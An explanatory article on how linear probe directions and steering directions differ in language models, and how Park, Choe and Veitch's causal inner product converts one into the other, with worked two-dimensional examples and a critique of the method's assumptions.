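# Probe directions and steering directions in language models, and the inner product that relates them

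## What do probing and steering each do with a direction?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. As it runs, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Many concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether a review is favourable, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those lists, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Probing uses a direction to detect a concept in the numbers, while steering uses one to alter the numbers so that the output takes on the concept or loses it. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in its favour (sentiment, truthfulness, the latitude of places) and exceptions such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

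At the last step of a language model, detecting a concept and changing it generally require two different vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proved this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* and gave a rule for converting one vector into the other.

### From a text to a prediction

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA-2, which Park, Choe and Veitch use in their experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The standard design is the transformer, a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The model looks up each token in an input table that holds one vector (a list of d numbers) per token, and passes these vectors up the stack. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. In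 "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector at "it" gradually comes to include information about the chicken and the road.

A hidden state, h, is the vector at one position after a given layer. It is the sum of the token's vector from the input table and everything the layers so far have added. In LLaMA-2, h has d = 4,096 entries.

The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position of the text x. This vector is the context embedding λ(x), and it depends on all of x. It is different from the vectors in the input table, which many textbooks, including Jurafsky and Martin, call the "embedding matrix". In that table, "king" has the same vector in every sentence.

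At that end the model has a second table, with an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y. The model takes the dot product of λ(x) with γ(y), which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This number, λ(x)ᵀγ(y), is the token's logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

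An invented model has d = 2 and three tokens: "king", "queen" and "roi", which is French for "king". The text is "Long live the", and its context embedding is λ(x) = (1, 1).

| Token | γ(y) | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (3, 1) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.67 |
| queen | (2, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.24 |
| roi | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.09 |

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The probability of "queen" divided by that of "king" is exp(3 − 4), about 0.37, and the exponent −1 equals the dot product of λ(x) with γ(queen) − γ(king). Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding table would not change any of the probabilities, so the theory uses only the differences between unembedding vectors.

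Lee and colleagues stress that the formula describes only the final layer. A hidden state in a middle layer affects the prediction only through all the layers above it, and no single dot product captures that effect. Yet the studies in their survey found that probing and steering both work best in the middle layers for sentiment and for removing toxic language. So λ(x) below always means the final-layer vector, to which the theorems apply, while h can come from any layer.

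### What counts as a concept

Park, Choe and Veitch treat a concept as something about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They consider only binary concepts and give each one an order, as in male⇒female. The order determines the sign of the concept's direction, so the direction for female⇒male points the opposite way.

A concept such as gender is defined by pairs of words that ideally differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". These are counterfactual pairs, since the second word is what the output would have been if only the gender had been different. The method assumes that the word alone determines the concept's value, as with "king", which is always male.

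In real vocabularies, words and tokens don't always match one to one. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own and is left out of the list of pairs. The French word "est" (east) does have a token, but the same token also begins "estuary" and "estrange", so all three share its vector.

People often want to change one concept without changing another, which makes sense only if the two can vary independently. Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable when every combination of their values is possible. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no output can be in both French and Russian.

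Two concepts are separable if they can vary independently, even if they are correlated in a particular collection of texts. If French texts happened to be mostly about men, gender and language would still be separable, but a French detector trained on those texts might score a text as more likely to be French because it is about a man.

If "reine" is at (1, 0) in the invented model, then γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(reine) − γ(roi) are both (−1, 0), so the step from the male word to the female word is the same in both languages. The step from English to French is (−1, −1) for both the male and female words. In a real model, these steps are only roughly equal.

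Word pairs work well for specifying grammar, gender and translation, but less well for other concepts. Lee and colleagues give the example of a well-known direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious counterpart to pair it with. Most practical work therefore specifies a concept with labelled texts. For instance, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses true and false answers to a set of questions for truthfulness, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. Such texts differ in many ways besides the label, so a direction derived from them may mix the concept with other features that tend to accompany it.

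### Reading a state and changing it

A linear probe is a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of the hidden state h. It outputs a score, the dot product wᵀh, and a high score counts as evidence that the concept is present. The usual way to find w is logistic regression, which fits w and b to the labelled texts by modelling the probability of the concept as σ(wᵀh + b). Here b is a constant offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

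Steering instead adds a vector v to the hidden state h while the model is running. The hidden state becomes h + αv, where the number α sets the strength, and the model continues from there. The model's weights do not change, so steering is easy to undo. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into choosing a concept, computing a vector for it, and adding that vector at particular layers during generation.

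The most common way to compute the vector is to take the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average hidden state of texts that have the concept and μ₀ is the average for texts that lack it. This requires no training.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how a language model comes to call an outside tool, uses both a probe and a steering vector. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts a tool call when the estimated probability is at least one half. The steering vector is the mean difference between the model's states in cases with and without a tool call, using states from before the model writes any reasoning. The experimenters added or subtracted this vector at strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

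A probe computes a single number from a state and leaves the model's computation unchanged, while steering replaces the state with a new one, which may change the prediction. In the invented model, let the probe for male⇒female be w = γ(queen) − γ(king) = (−1, 0). Its score on λ(x) = (1, 1) is −1, which correctly leans towards "king". Adding αv to a state changes the score by αwᵀv. If v = w, then wᵀv is the sum of the squared weights, which is positive, so steering with any positive α raises the probe's score. The effect of steering on the model's behaviour has to be checked separately.

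Probing and steering have different metrics. The usual metric for probes is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so doubling all of a probe's weights doesn't change it.

To evaluate steering, one measures how much the output moves towards the concept and how much it changes in unintended ways, called off-target effects. These are often measured with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over the outcomes y, weighted by P(y). It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. Sadeghi and Becker use it to compare next-token probabilities on neutral sentences with and without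 steering, so that a direction does not score better merely because it disturbs the model more.

Hidden states of texts with the same label vary more in some directions than in others. A covariance matrix Σ records this variation in a d-by-d table. The diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells show how far two entries rise and fall together. For a probe with weights w, the variance of the scores is wᵀΣw. The weights found by logistic regression depend on this variation, but the mean difference does not, so the two can point in quite different directions even when they come from the same texts.

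### Two kinds of object in the same format

A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, but they are different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement from one hidden state to another. A probe is a linear function that assigns a number to each hidden state.

A steering direction and a probe direction can be compared to a shopping basket and a price list. The basket might hold 2 kilograms of rice and 3 of flour, and the list might give the price per kilogram of each. Both are lists of two numbers, and their dot product is the bill. Two baskets can be added together, but adding the price list to the basket makes no sense, and a change of units shows this. Switching from kilograms to grams multiplies the numbers in the basket by a thousand and divides the prices by a thousand. The bill stays the same, but the "sum" of basket and prices comes out completely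 different.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that if every hidden state h in a language model is rewritten as Ah, for some invertible matrix A, then a displacement v must become Av, while a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. Researchers still routinely compare displacements and probes directly or use one as the other, which Yao and colleagues attribute to both being stored as lists of numbers.

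If a feature lies along a direction v, v may not be its best probe, because a good probe should also give zero on the directions of all the other features. A commenter made this point in the forum discussion *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering*. The commenter had first objected that v must be the best probe because nothing lines up with v better than v does, but reconsidered in a later edit.

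Turning a probe into a displacement requires an inner product. This is a rule that assigns a number to any two vectors, is linear in each, does not depend on their order, and gives a positive number when a nonzero vector is paired with itself. The most familiar example is the dot product, and others have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric positive-definite matrix. An inner product defines lengths and angles. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, and their cosine is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, which ranges from −1 to 1. In the invented model, the steps for gender, (−1, 0), and language, (−1, −1), have a cosine of about 0.71 under the dot product, but a different inner product would make them orthogonal.

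An inner product pairs each vector u with a linear function, which takes the inner product of its input with u, and pairs each linear function with a vector. Under the dot product, a vector and its paired function are given by the same list of numbers. Anyone who uses a probe's weights as a steering vector has therefore chosen the dot product, usually without noticing.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding the probe to the state "the standard approach", but also says that it contains a "basic type mismatch". The invented model shows what can go wrong. Adding the gender probe (−1, 0) to the context embedding (1, 1) gives (0, 1). The logits of "king" and "queen" are now both 1, as intended. But the logit of "roi" is now 0, and the ratio of its probability to that of "king" has risen from 0.14 to 0.37. These two words differ only in language, so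 the gender probe has also shifted probability towards French. Adding (−1, 1) instead also makes the logits of "queen" and "king" equal, but leaves the ratio of "roi" to "king" at 0.14.

The better steering vector is easy to find in two dimensions, where you can see every number. With a logistic regression probe in 4,096 dimensions, people often add the probe's weights to the activations and see what happens. When should that work?

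## Why does a concept have one direction for reading and another for writing?

In the invented model, the gender probe was (−1, 0), but the vector that changed gender without changing language was (−1, 1). Park, Choe and Veitch define the reading direction from pairs of words and the writing direction from pairs of texts, then connect them with a short lemma.

### The direction that reads

Let W be a concept such as male⇒female, and let Y(0) and Y(1) be the two words of a counterfactual pair, for instance "king" and "queen". The unembedding direction γ̄_W is a vector that satisfies the following equation for every such pair (Definition 2.1):

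γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

Under this definition, every step from a male word to its female counterpart points in the same direction. The number α can differ from pair to pair, so some steps may be longer than others, but it can't be negative, because that would reverse the concept from male-to-female to female-to-male. Any positive multiple of γ̄_W also satisfies the definition.

Theorem 2.2 turns this into a statement about predictions. Take the log-odds of "queen" against "king", which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This is the difference between their logits:

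log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = λ(x)ᵀγ(Y(1)) − λ(x)ᵀγ(Y(0)) = α λ(x)ᵀγ̄_W.

So γ̄_W is a linear probe, and its score times α is exactly the log-odds of the female word. (The paper's prose has "king" here, but the formula gives "queen".) For "roi" and "reine", α may differ, but the direction is the same. The probe comes from the unembedding table, so it requires no training on texts. It also has no offset b, so a score of zero always means that the two words are equally likely.

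### The direction that writes

The second definition starts from pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Let λ₀ and λ₁ be their context embeddings. The pair counts as a clean change of W if λ₁ makes W = 1 more probable than λ₀ does, and if, for every concept Z that is causally separable from W,

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

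The equation can be rearranged as P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀), which means that, given the gender of the next word, the word is equally likely to be French after either text. If λ₁ − λ₀ points in the same direction for all clean pairs, that direction is the embedding direction λ̄_W (Definition 2.3).

Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept are hard to find. The two sentences about the monarch, for example, might suggest different centuries as well as different genders. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore compute λ̄_W from γ̄_W with the causal inner product instead of looking for such pairs.

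Lemma 2.4 relates the two directions:

λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0, and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 for every Z causally separable from W.

The proof applies Theorem 2.2 to a clean pair. Going from λ₀ to λ₁ changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by α(λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ̄_W, which must be positive because λ₁ makes the female word relatively more likely. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" must stay the same, so (λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ̄_Z = 0. Since λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W, both results still hold when λ̄_W replaces λ₁ − λ₀.

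Theorem 2.5 describes the effect of steering by adding cλ̄_W to any context embedding. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" change by cα λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W, which grows with c, while the log-odds of "roi" against "king" change by cα λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z, which is zero for every c. The theorem covers only the odds within pairs of words, so the total probability of all four words may still change.

### A basis and its dual

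Suppose a model has d pairwise causally separable concepts whose unembedding directions γ̄₁, …, γ̄_d form a basis for the space. By Lemma 2.4, each λ̄ᵢ has a dot product of zero with every γ̄ⱼ except its own. If we scale each λ̄ᵢ so that λ̄ᵢᵀγ̄ᵢ = 1, the λ̄ vectors are the dual basis of the γ̄ vectors. If the γ̄ vectors are the columns of a matrix G, the λ̄ vectors are then the rows of G⁻¹.

You can find γ̄_W from word pairs for W alone, but λ̄_W also depends on all the other concepts, because it has to be perpendicular to each of their γ̄ vectors. If the γ̄ vector for language were different, the best vector for changing gender would be different too, even if the vectors for all gendered words stayed the same.

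Here is an example with two concepts, gender (W) and language (Z), in two dimensions. Let γ̄_W = (1, 0) and γ̄_Z = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and let α = 1 for all word pairs. The dot product of λ̄_W with (1, 0) must be 1, so its first entry is 1. Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) must be 0, so its second entry is −0.6/0.8 = −0.75. The same method gives λ̄_Z = (0, 1.25).

| Vector added to λ(x) | Length | Change in W log-odds | Change in Z log-odds |
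|---|---|---|---|
| γ̄_W = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| λ̄_W = (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| λ̄_W scaled to length 1 = (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| λ̄_Z = (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the probe γ̄_W multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" by e, or about 2.7. But it also multiplies the odds of "roi" against "king" by about 1.8, an unintended shift toward French. Adding the vector λ̄_W instead has the same effect on gender and no effect on language.

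Using the steering direction λ̄_W as a probe also fails. Suppose the context embedding changes by λ̄_Z, which changes only the language. The score of γ̄_W correctly stays the same, but the score of λ̄_W falls by 0.94, as if the next word had become more likely to be male.

The two directions coincide when γ̄_W is perpendicular to the γ̄ vectors of all separable concepts. For example, if γ̄_Z were (0, 1), λ̄_W would be (1, 0). *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a matched representation.

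### Strength and specificity

At equal length, the probe in the example moves gender by 1 and the clean vector moves it by only 0.8. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the vector of length 1 that has the largest dot product with γ̄_W is γ̄_W itself, scaled to length 1. So at the output layer, adding γ̄_W always raises the log-odds of its own concept, and no other direction raises them more per unit of Euclidean length. Equivalently, as Park, Nief and colleagues express it, adding the probe leads to the state nearest the starting point among all those with a given probe score.

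At a fixed length, a steering vector that changes W without changing Z has less effect on W the more the two concepts overlap. With two concepts in two dimensions, λ̄_W at length 1 has sin θ times the effect of γ̄_W at length 1, where θ is the angle between γ̄_W and γ̄_Z. This factor is 0.8 when the cosine between γ̄_W and γ̄_Z is 0.6, and 0.31 when the cosine is 0.95. The effect is smaller in the second case because λ̄_W excludes the part of γ̄_W that lies along γ̄_Z, which is most of γ̄_W.

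The duality therefore predicts that a probe direction will steer its own concept at the output layer but also disturb other concepts. It can't explain why a probe direction would fail to move its own concept. If that happens in a middle layer, there must be another cause. Later layers may alter the effect of the change, or the probe may have been reading something else. If an experiment compares the two vectors at equal length and measures only the log-odds of the target concept, γ̄_W will always do better at the output layer. The advantage of λ̄_W shows up only when the experiment also measures other concepts.

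Something similar seems to happen with hidden states before the output. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a longer list of features, most of them zero. Most features responded to only one of the four concepts, yet steering with a concept's top feature often changed several concepts. This shows that a feature can be selective for reading without being selective for writing, though it doesn't test Lemma 2.4, which applies only at the output.

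### In what sense is γ̄ an ideal probe?

Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that the unembedding direction γ̄_W "might be viewed as an ideal probing representation". They reason that the words in a counterfactual pair differ only in the concept, so γ̄_W doesn't pick up other concepts that happen to occur with it in texts. A trained probe can pick them up. For example, the French detector's output is affected by whether a text is about a man.

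In the example, suppose the female texts in the probe's training data are more often French, and training produces the probe w = γ̄_W + 0.5γ̄_Z = (1.3, 0.4). Adding w moves gender by 1.3 and language by 1.1, so the leak per unit of change in gender rises from 0.6 to 0.85. Replacing each γ̄ in w with its λ̄ gives λ̄_W + 0.5λ̄_Z = (1, −0.125), which moves gender by 1 and language by 0.5. This conversion removes the leakage that comes from the geometry but leaves the 0.5 that comes from the correlation in the training texts.

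How much this affects trained probes depends on the data. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, which let them control how often, say, positive sentiment occurred together with science. They trained probes on two fairly small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes tracked their concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.5, then got worse. Mild correlations therefore seem to do little harm, at least in grammar-generated sentences with four known concepts.

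*Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained on features that accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it. It found that highly accurate probes often rely heavily on such features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) uses a formal lemma to argue that it is difficult to train any classifier that doesn't use correlated features. High accuracy on held-out texts doesn't rule out this reliance, because the same correlations usually hold there too.

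Even so, γ̄_W is ideal only for predicting which word of a pair the model is more likely to output next, and this can differ from the properties of the text itself. For example, "The French word for king is" is in English, so a probe trained to recognise the language of a text should classify it as English. But the next word is probably "roi", so the unembedding direction for English⇒French should give the text a high score.

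Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between whether a feature can be decoded from a model's state and whether the model uses it to produce its output. Much of the work on probing concerns the first question in middle layers, while γ̄_W concerns the second at the last layer. They conclude that the causal inner product doesn't provide a general definition of linear representation. Park, Choe and Veitch write in a later paper with Todd Nief that it is generally unclear what makes an ideal probe.

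### How realistic are the premises?

Definition 2.1 requires the steps for all word pairs to be exactly parallel, which is a very strong condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that two steps are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the log-odds for one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds for the other in every possible text. For example, after the text "In chess, the most powerful piece is the", a good model will prefer "queen" to "king". If the steps were exactly parallel, it would also have to prefer "woman" to "man" and "actress" to "actor" there, though the text isn't about women.

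Park, Choe and Veitch tested how closely real word pairs meet this condition, using 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They left out one word pair at a time, averaged the steps of the remaining pairs, and measured how far the left-out step pointed along that average. For 26 of the concepts, the left-out steps lined up with the average much better than steps between random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Some of the averages are based on few pairs. Male⇒female had only 11 and pronoun⇒possessive only 4, compared with 63 for noun⇒plural.

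Such regularities also depend on which words are tested. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one called BATS. Park, Choe and Veitch took 22 of their 27 concepts from BATS.

If the step for a pair is αγ̄_W + e, where e is an error, then the log-odds for that pair are αλ(x)ᵀγ̄_W + λ(x)ᵀe. The probe misses the second term. Errors also affect steering: adding λ̄_W is no longer guaranteed to leave language unchanged, and may shift it slightly, by an amount that differs between word pairs. The theorems then describe an average tendency, which may be good enough for many purposes.

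A second premise is that one token reveals the concept. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most language models, fewer than 1% of the entries in the Open Multilingual WordNet, a dictionary database, are single tokens. Some concepts have no single-token words at all. The example words for "vegetarian", such as "meatless" and "herbivore", take several tokens each. Valois and colleagues therefore represent a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors instead of one vector.

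The problem also affects steering. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", one of the most likely next tokens in LLaMA-2 is "em", the beginning of "emperor". But "empress" starts with the same two letters, so the gender isn't determined until a later token.

The last premise is that there are enough concepts to determine the direction of λ̄_W. The equations in Lemma 2.4 do so only if d − 1 concepts are separable from W and their γ̄ vectors, together with γ̄_W, form a basis. For LLaMA-2, d − 1 is 4,095. Park, Choe and Veitch estimated directions for only 27 concepts, including W, and some of these are nearly combinations of others. For example, French⇒German followed by German⇒Spanish amounts to French⇒Spanish. Requiring λ̄_W to be perpendicular to at most 26 directions leaves a space of at least 4,070 dimensions to choose from. Many vectors could therefore change gender without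 affecting any of the other concepts on the list, and testing those concepts couldn't identify which vector is λ̄_W.

There can also be too many concepts for an exact λ̄_W to exist. Valois and colleagues point out that possible concepts far outnumber dimensions and overlap in meaning, so their vectors don't form a basis. An exact λ̄_W exists only if the γ̄ vectors of all concepts separable from W lie in a single hyperplane, a flat subspace with d − 1 dimensions. If they spanned the whole space, only the zero vector would be perpendicular to all of them, and steering W would also shift at least one of the other concepts.

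Even with a full basis, steering one concept without affecting any others could greatly weaken the effect on that concept. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so steering with one hardly affects the other. For this reason, Lee and colleagues warn that near-orthogonality is weak evidence that two concepts are causally separable. But a vector perpendicular to 4,095 random directions must lie on the one remaining line, and a random γ̄_W typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with that line. Per unit of length, that vector would have about 1/64 of the probe's effect on the concept. With only 26 random directions to avoid, it would keep more than 99% of the effect. Concept directions in real models aren't random, so the loss could be much smaller, but it depends on how many concepts the steering must leave unchanged.

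## How does the causal inner product turn a probe into a steering vector?

Finding λ̄_W directly would require the unembedding directions of thousands of other concepts, and nobody has word pairs for that many. Park, Choe and Veitch instead use a single matrix M, computed from the unembedding table, to convert every γ̄ into its λ̄. M comes from an inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal.

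### Training does not choose an inner product

A model's training objective depends only on token probabilities, and many different sets of vectors give the same probabilities. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every context embedding λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) gives the logit λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹Aγ(y) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y), so no probability changes. But the angles between unembedding vectors can change. For example, the directions γ̄_W = (1, 0) for gender and γ̄_Z = (0.6, 0.8) for language have a cosine of 0.6, and the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) demonstrates the same effect in an image network, where changes of coordinates altered cosines and nearest neighbours but not the network's function. So the training objective gives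 no reason to measure angles between unembedding vectors with the dot product.

### From the reading direction to the writing direction

Park, Choe and Veitch choose an inner product based on the meaning of the concepts. They call an inner product causal if ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0 whenever the concepts W and Z are causally separable (Definition 3.1). Like any inner product, it has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where the matrix M is symmetric and positive-definite (uᵀMu > 0 for every nonzero u).

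An inner product pairs each vector with a linear function through the Riesz isomorphism. It pairs γ̄_W with the function v ↦ ⟨γ̄_W, v⟩ = (Mγ̄_W)ᵀv, whose weights are Mγ̄_W. A context embedding λ(x) also acts as a linear function on unembedding vectors, mapping each γ(y) to the logit λ(x)ᵀγ(y). The weights Mγ̄_W are therefore the right type of object to add to a context embedding.

Theorem 3.2 says that the Riesz isomorphism sends each concept's reading direction to its writing direction, so λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W up to a positive factor. To prove it, one checks that Mγ̄_W satisfies both conditions of Lemma 2.4:

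- Its dot product with γ̄_W is γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_W, which is positive because M is positive-definite.
- Its dot product with γ̄_Z is γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z, which is zero for every separable Z by the definition of a causal inner product.

The theorem also assumes that W has d − 1 separable concepts, which is enough for these conditions to determine a single direction. Therefore, λ̄_W and Mγ̄_W must point the same way.

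For the two concepts in the example, let G be the matrix with columns γ̄_W and γ̄_Z. Suppose that both have length 1 under the causal inner product. Together with orthogonality, this means GᵀMG = I, where I is the identity matrix, and so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. The numbers are:

GGᵀ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and M = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]].

Multiplying M by (1, 0) gives (1, −0.75), the vector that changed gender without changing language. Multiplying M by (0.6, 0.8) gives (0, 1.25), which is λ̄_Z.

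### What orthogonality leaves open

The calculation assumed that both directions have length 1, but the definition doesn't specify their lengths. For d basis concepts, orthogonality gives d(d − 1)/2 equations, one per pair, while a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. This leaves d free parameters, which would be 4,096 in LLaMA-2.

These numbers can be taken to be the squared lengths eᵢ = ⟨γ̄ᵢ, γ̄ᵢ⟩ of the basis directions. If E is the diagonal matrix that contains them, every solution has the form

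M = (G⁻¹)ᵀ E G⁻¹.

For a basis concept, this gives Mγ̄ᵢ = eᵢλ̄ᵢ, where λ̄ᵢ is the dual basis vector. The free parameter eᵢ changes only the length of the steering vector, which the steering strength α can offset.

The parameters affect other concepts more. If γ̄_V = c₁γ̄₁ + … + c_dγ̄_d, then Mγ̄_V = c₁e₁λ̄₁ + … + c_de_dλ̄_d, so they determine how the parts are weighted. For example, let V be the change from "king" to "reine", which combines gender and language, with γ̄_V = γ̄_W + γ̄_Z = (1.6, 0.8).

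| e_W | e_Z | Mγ̄_W | Mγ̄_V | Effect of Mγ̄_V on gender and language log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0.5) | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 4 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 4.25) | 1 and 4 |

The steering vector for gender is the same in both rows, but the one for V differs by about 50 degrees. Theorem 3.2 doesn't rule this out, because it requires other concepts that are separable from V, and gender and language are not.

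This also matters for trained probes. With e_W = e_Z = 1, converting the contaminated probe γ̄_W + 0.5γ̄_Z cut its leakage into language from 0.85 to 0.5 per unit of gender. With e_Z = 4, the leakage after conversion is 2. Conversion can therefore increase a contaminated probe's leakage, even if the inner product is causal.

### Estimating M from the vocabulary

The formula for M still requires G, and therefore the directions of d concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch eliminate G with an assumption about words. For example, learning that a token drawn at random from the vocabulary is French should tell you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, Assumption 3.3 says that the scores λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ are independent when W and Z are separable and γ is the unembedding vector of a uniformly drawn token. The proof requires only that the scores are uncorrelated.

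The covariance of the two scores is λ̄_WᵀCov(γ)λ̄_Z, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the rows of the unembedding table. By assumption, this is zero for every pair of different basis concepts. The dual vectors λ̄ᵢ are the columns of (G⁻¹)ᵀ, so

G⁻¹ Cov(γ) (G⁻¹)ᵀ = D⁻¹

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. Solving for Cov(γ) and inverting gives

Cov(γ)⁻¹ = (G⁻¹)ᵀ D G⁻¹.

This is the general form of M with E = D, so the inverse covariance matrix is a causal inner product for the basis concepts. You can compute it without knowing what those concepts are.

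Theorem 3.4 states this result with each γ̄ᵢ scaled to length 1 under M, so that M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and the free parameters are the diagonal entries of D = GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G. The experiments use D = I, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, though the paper states, "We do not have a principle for picking out a unique choice of D." This choice gives the scores λ̄ᵀγ variance 1 across the vocabulary for every concept, which in effect assumes that all concepts vary equally.

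We can illustrate the estimate with a vocabulary of four words, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0.6, 0.8) and "reine" at (1.6, 0.8). Here Cov(γ) = [[0.34, 0.12], [0.12, 0.16]], and its inverse is [[4, −3], [−3, 8.5]], which is four times the M computed above. The inverse maps the gender probe (1, 0) to (4, −3), a multiple of (1, −0.75).

### Is the assumption true?

The estimate worked perfectly because the four words include each combination of gender and language once. If "reine" is missing from the vocabulary, gender and language have a correlation of −0.5 among the remaining three words. The inverse covariance then sends (1, 0) to a multiple of (1, −0.125). Adding that vector moves language by 0.5 per unit of gender, compared with 0.6 for adding the probe itself, so the conversion reduces the change in language only slightly.

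One missing word hardly matters in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but a systematic gap would. If a tokenizer split feminine nouns into pieces more often in French than in English, gender and language would be correlated across the vocabulary, even though either could still be changed without changing the other. Tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole, so correlations in ordinary text could produce such gaps. The assumption also covers digits, punctuation and word fragments, for which gender has no clear meaning.

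Park, Choe and Veitch check the assumption by plotting the scores of all LLaMA-2 tokens. The scores for male⇒female and English⇒French are uncorrelated, while those for two related verb concepts are correlated. But they computed the steering vectors as λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, so the covariance of the scores is

λ̄_WᵀCov(γ)λ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z,

which is just the estimated inner product of the two concepts. The check repeats the test of orthogonality in another form and provides no independent evidence.

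That test is weak because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, attributes the orthogonality to this effect and to whitening, which multiplies the unembedding vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) to give them equal variance in every direction. The critique found the same near-orthogonality for joy and sadness, for categories of random objects, and for an untrained unembedding table.

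*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) estimates a direction in Gemma-2B for each of 593 noun categories, such as mammals, using some of the words in that category. Held-out words from the same category usually scored close to the predicted value, but not when the unembedding vectors were shuffled among the words as a control. The directions therefore carry meaning, but this result doesn't show that the right angles between them are meaningful too.

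The pairs that are not orthogonal may be more informative. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 contrasts between languages in three models. The paper acknowledges that whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality, but the exceptions it found followed known similarities between languages, a pattern that random vectors wouldn't explain.

Near-orthogonality is useful for steering whatever its cause. If γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z is close to zero, adding λ̄_W hardly changes the log-odds for Z, because this quantity equals λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z. The critique therefore weakens the claim that the inner product reveals how a model organises meaning more than it weakens the case for using it to avoid leakage. But if opposites such as joy and sadness are orthogonal, adding the vector for joy won't reduce sadness, and one would have to use the difference between the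 two vectors instead.

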